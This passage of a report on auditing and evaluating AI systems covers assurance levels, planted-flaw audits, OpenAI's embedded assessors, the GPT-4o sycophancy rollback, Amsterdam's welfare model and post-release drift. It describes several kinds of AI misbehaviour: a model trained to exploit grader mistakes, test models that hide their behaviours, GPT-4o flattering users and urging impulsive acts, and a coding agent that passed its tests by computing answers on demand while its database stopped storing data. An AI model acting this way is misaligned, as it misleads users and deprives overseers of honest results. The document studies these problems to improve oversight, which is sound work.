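Developers have reason to be careful with outside evaluators, who may overhear trade secrets on site or, if their security is weak, give attackers a route to the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, supervised rooms and a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor. They argue that under these rules an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

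Technology can keep both the model and the questions private in some tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Google supplied the model and AVERI supplied the questions, both encrypted. Both went into a sealed part of Google's hardware, which ran code that the parties had approved. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Google kept its model private and never saw the questions, so it could not train on them. The method protects black-box tests very well, but it can't be used for staff interviews.

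### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits may both find no serious problems after very different amounts of work. To show this difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each indicating how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
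| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box tests of several versions, some internal documents | Most of the company's statements about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
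| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Very little, such as the soundness of long-established cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

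An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policy and its documents. An AAL-2 audit can also reveal sloppy practice and selective reporting, because the auditors repeat some of the company's tests and compare its records with what staff tell them. Neither would reliably expose a company hiding a model. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-funded organisation determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envisage uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

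The proposal's summary describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but a later passage calls AAL-3 at least very difficult and only AAL-4 infeasible. The dates in the table for these two levels also assume that large investments begin soon. For now, the proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It roughly estimates costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million a year for the higher levels. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including AVERI, METR and Apollo, so they have a stake in demand for audits. The scheme is still useful to a sceptical reader because it requires auditors to state what they took on trust.

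No one has measured how often audits at each level reach the right conclusion. The levels rank audits by effort and access, on the reasonable assumption that audits with more of both will find more.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

One way to measure auditors' success is to plant a flaw in a model and see who finds it. Anthropic researchers did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The flaw was that the model aimed to get high scores from the automated grader that developers use in training, including by exploiting the grader's supposed mistakes. One symptom was that the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because the grader supposedly scored recipes with chocolate higher.

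Four teams who knew nothing about the flaw investigated the model for up to three days. Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included unusual prompts, searches of the data and interpretability tools, which relate activity inside a network to concepts people can understand. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim.

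This result fits the argument for deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. The team that failed may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams all had both the internals and the training data, so the exercise cannot separate the value of one from that of the other. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate from 30% to 95%. The exercise included no model without a planted flaw, so it cannot be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

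The higher the detection rate, the more reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find three-quarters of such flaws, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to 2.7%. If they find 13%, it lowers the chance only to 8.8%.

The second figure comes from Anthropic's later work on automated auditors. In July 2025 the company reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the results of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these rates are out of date, but combining many investigations probably still helps.

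*AuditBench* (2026) used 56 models instead of one. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, that it did not disclose when asked. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model messages and studied the replies. Some tools that worked well alone helped little when the agent had to decide how to use them. This suggests that more access does not by itself produce better audits, because the auditor also has to know how to use it. Success also varied a lot with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which makes it hard to predict how well auditors would find flaws that arise by accident.

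### New York City's hiring law

Most field evidence about compulsory audits comes from a narrower kind of system. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

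The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = (selection rate for the group) / (selection rate for the most selected group)

If the software selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 15% / 20%, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the software picks good candidates.

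For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such software, and an employer can conclude that its software falls outside the law because people play a large enough part in the decision. It need not disclose that conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

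The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. City helpline staff failed to direct 75% of the auditors' test calls to the right place. Complaints are also a poor trigger for investigations because rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part.

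The law had problems with the first step of the audit, the scope, and the last, the response. The calculation in between was well defined and another auditor could repeat it, but that does little for applicants if employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit and nobody has to act on the result. A more demanding audit can still leave problems in place, as Amsterdam found with a welfare model that it had examined closely before a trial.

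### How often companies respond

For frontier models, researchers have looked for responses systematically. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. All the reports were by outsiders, though not all were audits in the strict sense. Of the 1,120 separate findings in the reports, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that could point to a safety hazard under the developers' own policies, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk.

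For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Private repairs would not appear in the public record either, and this is the main reason for caution. A company may fix a weakness quietly because describing the repair would help attackers, or because its lawyers prefer silence. It may also have fixed the problem before the evaluators published. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that led developers to correct faults before release. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on the share of findings that companies ignored. The true share could be much lower, but public evidence can't show by how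 much.

Governments did not often intervene either. The researchers could trace some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. In food, medicines and finance, by comparison, oversight bodies have formal procedures for access, response and follow-up. The researchers conclude that similar rules would make AI companies' responses more consistent. Stephen Casper, the study's first author, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so the three works come from overlapping groups who already favoured stronger outside scrutiny. The count of findings is still the best evidence available, and companies could easily correct it by publishing what they fixed.

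An unexplained repair is only a little better than none for a customer such as the railway, because the customer can't tell whether the problem is gone.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

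According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which makes tools for examining models' internals, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to consulting than to auditing, as Mowshowitz also observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

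Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete set of terms. The table compares the pilots with what Charnock and colleagues recommended two months earlier.

| | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues | In OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of employees who do similar work; the company must explain any refusal | A selection of models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
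| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every three months | One final report from Transluce, with no results on internal-only models; two reports from Apollo |
| Redaction | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; the assessors can tell readers if this affected their conclusions |
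| Disputes | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body | OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI argues that this is a first phase and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

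Critics compare the programme with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the four assessors had narrow access, that only two seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Transluce itself describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four organisations good choices, but thinks it falls well short of the pledge.

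Two of the restrictions seem more serious than the others. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an internal test led to the Hugging Face incident. The board's committee will still receive the full findings. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but also lets it refuse to confirm something true.

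However, assessors may report what OpenAI refused. Transluce will list the access it asked for, the answers it got and how those answers affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI declined to confirm something. This will at least show readers where the gaps are, which few earlier evaluations did. The Apollo and Transluce pilots lie somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2, judging by their access and time.

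### Who pays, and who is available

A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI is still supplying the computers and office space and had to approve the individual staff. OpenAI will also decide how much access Transluce gets in a larger assessment planned for early 2027. An unpaid auditor that depends on the company's goodwill for its next project has a reason to avoid a quarrel. A forum post, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies at all, and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from the developers. The complaint about the burden of proof has some force when people treat the absence of an alarming result as evidence of safety, but less when an evaluator says openly that its evidence is inconclusive,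 as Apollo did with Astra.

Funding audits from outside the audited company helps only partly. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurs among the funders of outside evaluators, and that developers fund some of the groups that help evaluate their models. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. Kalkar and colleagues consider an intermediary fund, so that the company neither picks nor pays its evaluator.

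Exit clauses can also undermine independence. Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. That might persuade nervous companies to take part. But if companies used the clause mainly after bad results, the published audits would be mostly favourable, and readers could not correct for the missing ones.

Even well-funded independent auditors would be short of people. Few organisations can do this work, and those that can must take staff from other evaluations. Apollo's six people spent four months, or two person-years, on one group of questions at one company. Larger firms could add capacity. Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture, but that partnership may make Accenture less suitable to audit Anthropic.

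Several US states hope to build up the profession through independent verification organisations, which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require any company to hire a designated organisation. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five such organisations. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require an assessment every six months, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

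Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors and make it harder for companies to shop around. But it can't by itself supply agreed criteria, and Kalkar and colleagues note that many of these bills acknowledge the lack of standards. They also worry that lawmakers have designed the system around frontier developers and catastrophic risks, with little thought for businesses like the railway that build on other companies' models. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations that could benefit from a wider remit, but New York's experience supports their concern about design. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a poorly constructed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company could point to its licensed auditor after an accident, even if the audit didn't cover the part that failed.

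## Survey and case reports of releases that passed their checks

Companies often find faults in AI systems that had passed their checks before release. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed businesses about this several times in 2026. In its October survey, 42% of respondents who test AI before release said that testing had missed failures, and about half of those reached customers (Kota, 2026, *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*).

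### How much the surveys can show

Kota gives no sample size or exact wording for the October question. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* describes its June survey in more detail, with answers from 157 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. VentureBeat asked whether, in the past 12 months, their organisation had deployed an agent or language-model feature that passed its internal evaluations but then caused a failure that affected customers. Half said yes, including a quarter who had seen it happen more than once. Another 36% said no, 8% ran no evaluations before release, and 6% did not track causes closely enough to know. VentureBeat at one point describes the 50% as a share of the organisations that run evaluations, but the four figures add up to 100%, so it must be a share of all respondents. Among organisations that run evaluations, the figure is about 54%.

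Results vary a lot between surveys. In August, 61% of respondents who run evaluations reported a failure of this kind, according to Plumb (2026) in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. If half of October's 42% had failures that reached customers, the comparable figure fell to about 21% in two months. Companies can't have improved that quickly if both questions covered the previous 12 months, because ten of those months were the same. The surveys more likely differed in their wording or respondents. The respondents also chose to take part, and people who recently had an embarrassing failure may be more willing to answer questions about reliability.

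Even a perfect sample would measure the share of companies that had a failure, which is a poor guide to how often releases fail. A company that releases four AI features a year has a 42% chance of at least one failure if each feature has about a 13% chance of failing. A company that releases 50 has the same 42% chance if each feature has only about a 1% chance of failing. The surveys also count a single wrong answer the same as a serious incident, and they omit faults that testing caught.

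Some failures probably go unnoticed. In June, 23% of organisations automatically checked whether their agents' answers were right, while 51% monitored only whether the agents were running properly, which would not detect a confident wrong answer.

According to Kota, the 24% of respondents in October who let agents change live systems without human review reported far more failures that testing had missed. That doesn't show human review would have prevented them, because these companies may also release changes more often. Many companies have become more cautious anyway. Plumb reports that the share of organisations with autonomous agents that allowed some unreviewed changes, or were building towards it, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The two surveys had different respondents, but the share also fell from 88% to 61% among people who make the final decision on buying AI.

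In June, VentureBeat asked what most reduced trust in automated evaluations. The most common answer, from 29% of respondents, was that the results matched real-world outcomes poorly. Detailed accounts of individual releases can show why this happens, which the surveys can't.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

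The problem began in training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

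One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

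The combined model then went through OpenAI's review. For its most capable models and for risky new products, the company also assesses severe risks such as cyberattacks and has testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The other stages were these:

| Stage | What OpenAI measured or judged | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
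| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who spent time talking to it | Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users could cause direct harm with it, and how it answered on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who received the new model | Favourable |

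None of these stages had an acceptance criterion for sycophancy, although OpenAI knew about the risk. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

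The personality tests lacked construct validity as a measure of sycophancy, so good scores on them did not show that the model avoided it. The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just begun to use as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to please users in the moment would do well on it. Someone who enjoys hearing that a bad plan is brilliant may also regret it a month later. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

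The expert testers came closest to finding the fault but did not identify it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's vague doubts justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, argued in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. That criticism is fair in hindsight, but the experts' description, "slightly off", gave OpenAI little to act on. Investigating their doubts before deciding would have been better. For example, a tester could have run a metamorphic test, showing the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. A much warmer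 review of the user's own plan would have been a sign of sycophancy.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear from user feedback and the company's internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

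#### The new release rules

On May 2, OpenAI announced that it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It had previously used evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI said it would add evaluations of sycophancy, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would let volunteers try some updates before general release. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

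The sycophancy evaluations address the specific fault, while the commitment to act on expert judgement could help with faults that nobody has thought to measure. The commitment is hard to assess from outside because OpenAI still decides how strong the experts' doubts must be before it acts on them. The best evidence of whether it works would be a record of every release that testers had doubts about, including what OpenAI decided and what happened afterwards.

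### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had an acceptance criterion for the problem it feared most. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations of applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It estimated that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

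Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid characteristics that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can easily trace.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, points out two problems with this data. Staff had judged somewhat subjectively which cases were worth investigating, so the model could learn their biases. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all welfare recipients.

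#### Four ways to measure fairness

Lighthouse Reports compared how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants not needing investigation whom the model flags anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |
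| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |

On three of the measures, the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate, however, was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that flags on them were more often mistaken.

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Groups with equal false positive shares can still have different false positive rates, because the rate is the share divided by the proportion of the group that needs no investigation. From the figures above, that proportion was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city's measure would have shown no bias, but a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, compared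 with 37% for a similar non-Dutch applicant. The difference between 53% and 40% could itself reflect bias, since it depends on the judgement of the staff who labelled the cases.

#### Reviews and objections

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. They dropped some variables, including age, in response to its feedback, but the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

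Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, raised a more technical objection in 2023, after the city had corrected the model for bias against migrants as a group. He warned that the correction would not guarantee fair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women. Members of the elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin a live trial.

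#### The correction and the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured the mistakes of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often.

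To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each training example had. Among the cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the cases that did not. This nearly eliminated the difference in false positive share between the two groups. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and the model became even more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents compared with other people. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

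In the national register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at selecting applications to investigate. The live pilot, in which a flag could now lead to a real investigation, ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications.

| | Original model, before the pilot | Corrected model, before the pilot | Live pilot |
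|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wrong flags 30% more likely for non-Dutch applicants | Nearly equal | Wrong flags more likely for Dutch applicants |
| Sex | Wrong flags 14% more likely for men | No correction attempted | Wrong flags 22% more likely for women |
| Accuracy compared with caseworkers | Not reported | 20% better in internal tests | No better |

The model also flagged more people than the old process, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. According to the figures for Dutch applicants, the original model flagged about 44% of the cases that deserved investigation and 26% of the others. When 47% of cases deserve investigation, 60% of its flags are correct. If only 20% of cases did, and the model flagged both groups at the same rates, 30% of its flags would be correct. The city could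 have reduced the flags by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the difference. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 18 more wrong flags, and the confidence interval for the difference would include zero. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men instead, the same relative difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The 22% figure alone therefore doesn't show how strong the pilot's evidence of bias was.

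Accounts of the pilot also conflict on whether people kept screening applications alongside the model. According to the Pulitzer Center article, both a person and the model reviewed each application. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If that is right, the conclusion that the model was no better than caseworkers depends on comparing applications from different periods.

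The exact figures are also uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it repeated parts of that analysis. The totals still largely agree with the city's internal reports.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve and test it. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown great bias.

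The city went back to its caseworkers. Its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch citizens, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a decision in favour of a biased process. Whether Smart Check was unfit for release therefore depends on whether it is judged against a standard of no bias or against the caseworkers. Nobody had shown that it was free of bias or that it was worse than the caseworkers.

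### Which checks were right

Both systems did well on measurements made before release, but for different reasons. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. There can be a requirement gap between what people want and what they write down, or a model gap between the conditions testers assume and those in real use. In Lorica's example, a coding agent made a database about six times faster and passed its tests, although the database had stopped storing data. The agent had found a pattern in the test data that let it calculate each answer on demand. Nobody had written down that a database must store what users give it, and real users' data would not have followed the pattern.

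OpenAI's failure was close to a requirement gap, except that the company had written down its objection to sycophancy and then left it out of the release criteria. Amsterdam mainly had a model gap, because it measured the quality it cared about but the results did not hold for the applications that arrived in the summer of 2023.

Amsterdam's live pilot exposed bias, but OpenAI's A/B test with real users did not expose sycophancy. The pilot measured bias directly, using a definition the city had chosen beforehand. OpenAI measured whether users liked the model, and they did. A sycophancy score from the same A/B test might have revealed the problem before the full release.

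Human judgement was more reliable than the scores in both cases, but neither group of critics predicted exactly what would happen. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem without identifying it. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council feared discrimination, and the pilot found signs of bias, though not against the groups the city had worried about most. The council mainly objected that screening every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate. No pilot could settle that objection, because it would apply equally to an accurate and unbiased model.

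The outside approvals in Amsterdam gave little warning, but the reviewers were not necessarily careless. A data protection officer can correctly conclude that a city handles personal data lawfully even if the model performs badly. It would be a mistake to count several approvals as several pieces of evidence that the model works, because the reviewers may have examined other questions.

### What published failures leave out

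These cases show how a check can miss a problem, but not how often it does. Newspapers rarely report that a company tested an update, released it and had no trouble. Companies also have little reason to publicise an update they held back.

This makes it hard to know how much weight to give to doubts like those of OpenAI's testers. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, five of which are seriously flawed. Its experts doubt four of the five flawed updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones. If the company releases them all, outsiders may hear about the four flawed updates and conclude that it should always listen to its experts. But if it blocked every update the experts doubted, 19 of the 23 blocked updates would be sound. That could still be worthwhile if a flawed update did enough harm, or if a quick follow-up test could tell the four flawed updates from the 19 sound ones.

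Published cases are also more likely to involve organisations that keep good records and share them. Lighthouse Reports could study Smart Check in detail because Amsterdam had measured bias and released the results. Rotterdam told the newsroom that it had never run code designed to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. A reader who compared the cities by their published bias figures could easily conclude that Amsterdam was worse, even though it had been more careful.

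The city might have been wrong to stop Smart Check. With a higher threshold and another year of testing, the system might have become fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, so this possibility will probably not be tested.

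## Measurements of how performance changes after release

After one short pilot, Amsterdam could not tell how much of the reversal in its welfare model's bias was due to chance and how much to a change in the applications. Researchers who have followed fixed models for years, or over hundreds of thousands of cases, can separate the two more easily. One group's models failed immediately on newer data, while other models kept ranking people correctly for eight years.

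### Five ways a true result can stop being true

Let x be an input, such as a passenger's message, and y the right answer, such as "urgent". A test measures performance for one joint distribution of the two, which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given message. Five kinds of change can make a test result out of date:

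- The inputs change, so p(x) moves while p(y | x) stays the same. After a timetable change, more passengers may write about missed connections. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- The relation between inputs and right answers changes, so p(y | x) moves. If the railway adopts new compensation rules, the same message calls for a different refund. This is outcome shift, or concept drift.
- The base rate changes, so p(y) moves while p(x | y) stays the same. Urgent messages might become rarer but look the same as before.
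- Users adapt to the system. Passengers may learn that the word "emergency" gets them a human, and start using it for lost umbrellas.
- The system changes, because someone updates the model, connects a new tool or lets it save notes in a memory. The same message then gets a different response.

Several of these can happen together. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to split a change in the average error between the first two. Suppose messages about disruption rise from 20% to 40% of the total, and new compensation rules raise the assistant's error rate on them from 20% to 25%, while its error rate on simple questions stays at 4%.

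- Old mix, old error rates: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%
- New mix, old error rates: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%
- New mix, new error rates: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 25% = 12.4%

The new mix accounts for 3.2 points of the increase and the new rules for 2, so teaching the assistant the new rules would remove less than half of the increase. Passengers with simple questions would have noticed no change, which the overall average doesn't show. Singh and colleagues built a statistical test for this problem. It checks whether performance has worsened by more than a chosen tolerance in any reasonably large subgroup, even if the average has barely moved.

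### The same model with rarer positives

A change in the base rate can make a system fail its acceptance criterion even if it handles each kind of message exactly as before. Suppose the assistant has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and receives 1,000 messages a month.

| | One message in ten is urgent | One message in fifty is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 100 | 20 |
| Urgent messages flagged | 90 | 18 |
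| Other messages flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Precision | 90 / 180 = 50% | 18 / 116 = 15.5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

If the railway required a precision of at least 40%, the assistant would pass in the first month and fail in the second. Its specificity would have to rise to about 98.2% to keep precision at 50%.

The assistant makes 100 mistakes in each month, so the failure doesn't mean it has become less accurate. The failure may still matter, because staff who find that more than four alerts in five are needless may stop reading them, and then they will miss the real emergencies.

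The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. They often change too, because whatever makes urgent messages rarer may also make them easier or harder to recognise.

### Circuit boards: failure on the first later batch

Electronics factories use cameras to check the soldering on circuit boards. The cameras raise many false alarms, so people inspect every rejected board again. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, trained models to recognise the false alarms and save some of this work. They decided in advance that a model had to remove at least 40% of the false alarms and let through no more than 1% of the defective boards.

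The researchers put the data in date order and split it in half. They randomly chose 80% of the older half to build the models and used the other 20% to test them. They divided the newer half into five consecutive slices to simulate a factory checking the models five times after it started using them. Two models met both targets on the test data, on average over ten runs with different random seeds. Both let through far too many defective boards on all five later slices.

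| Share of defective boards let through | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
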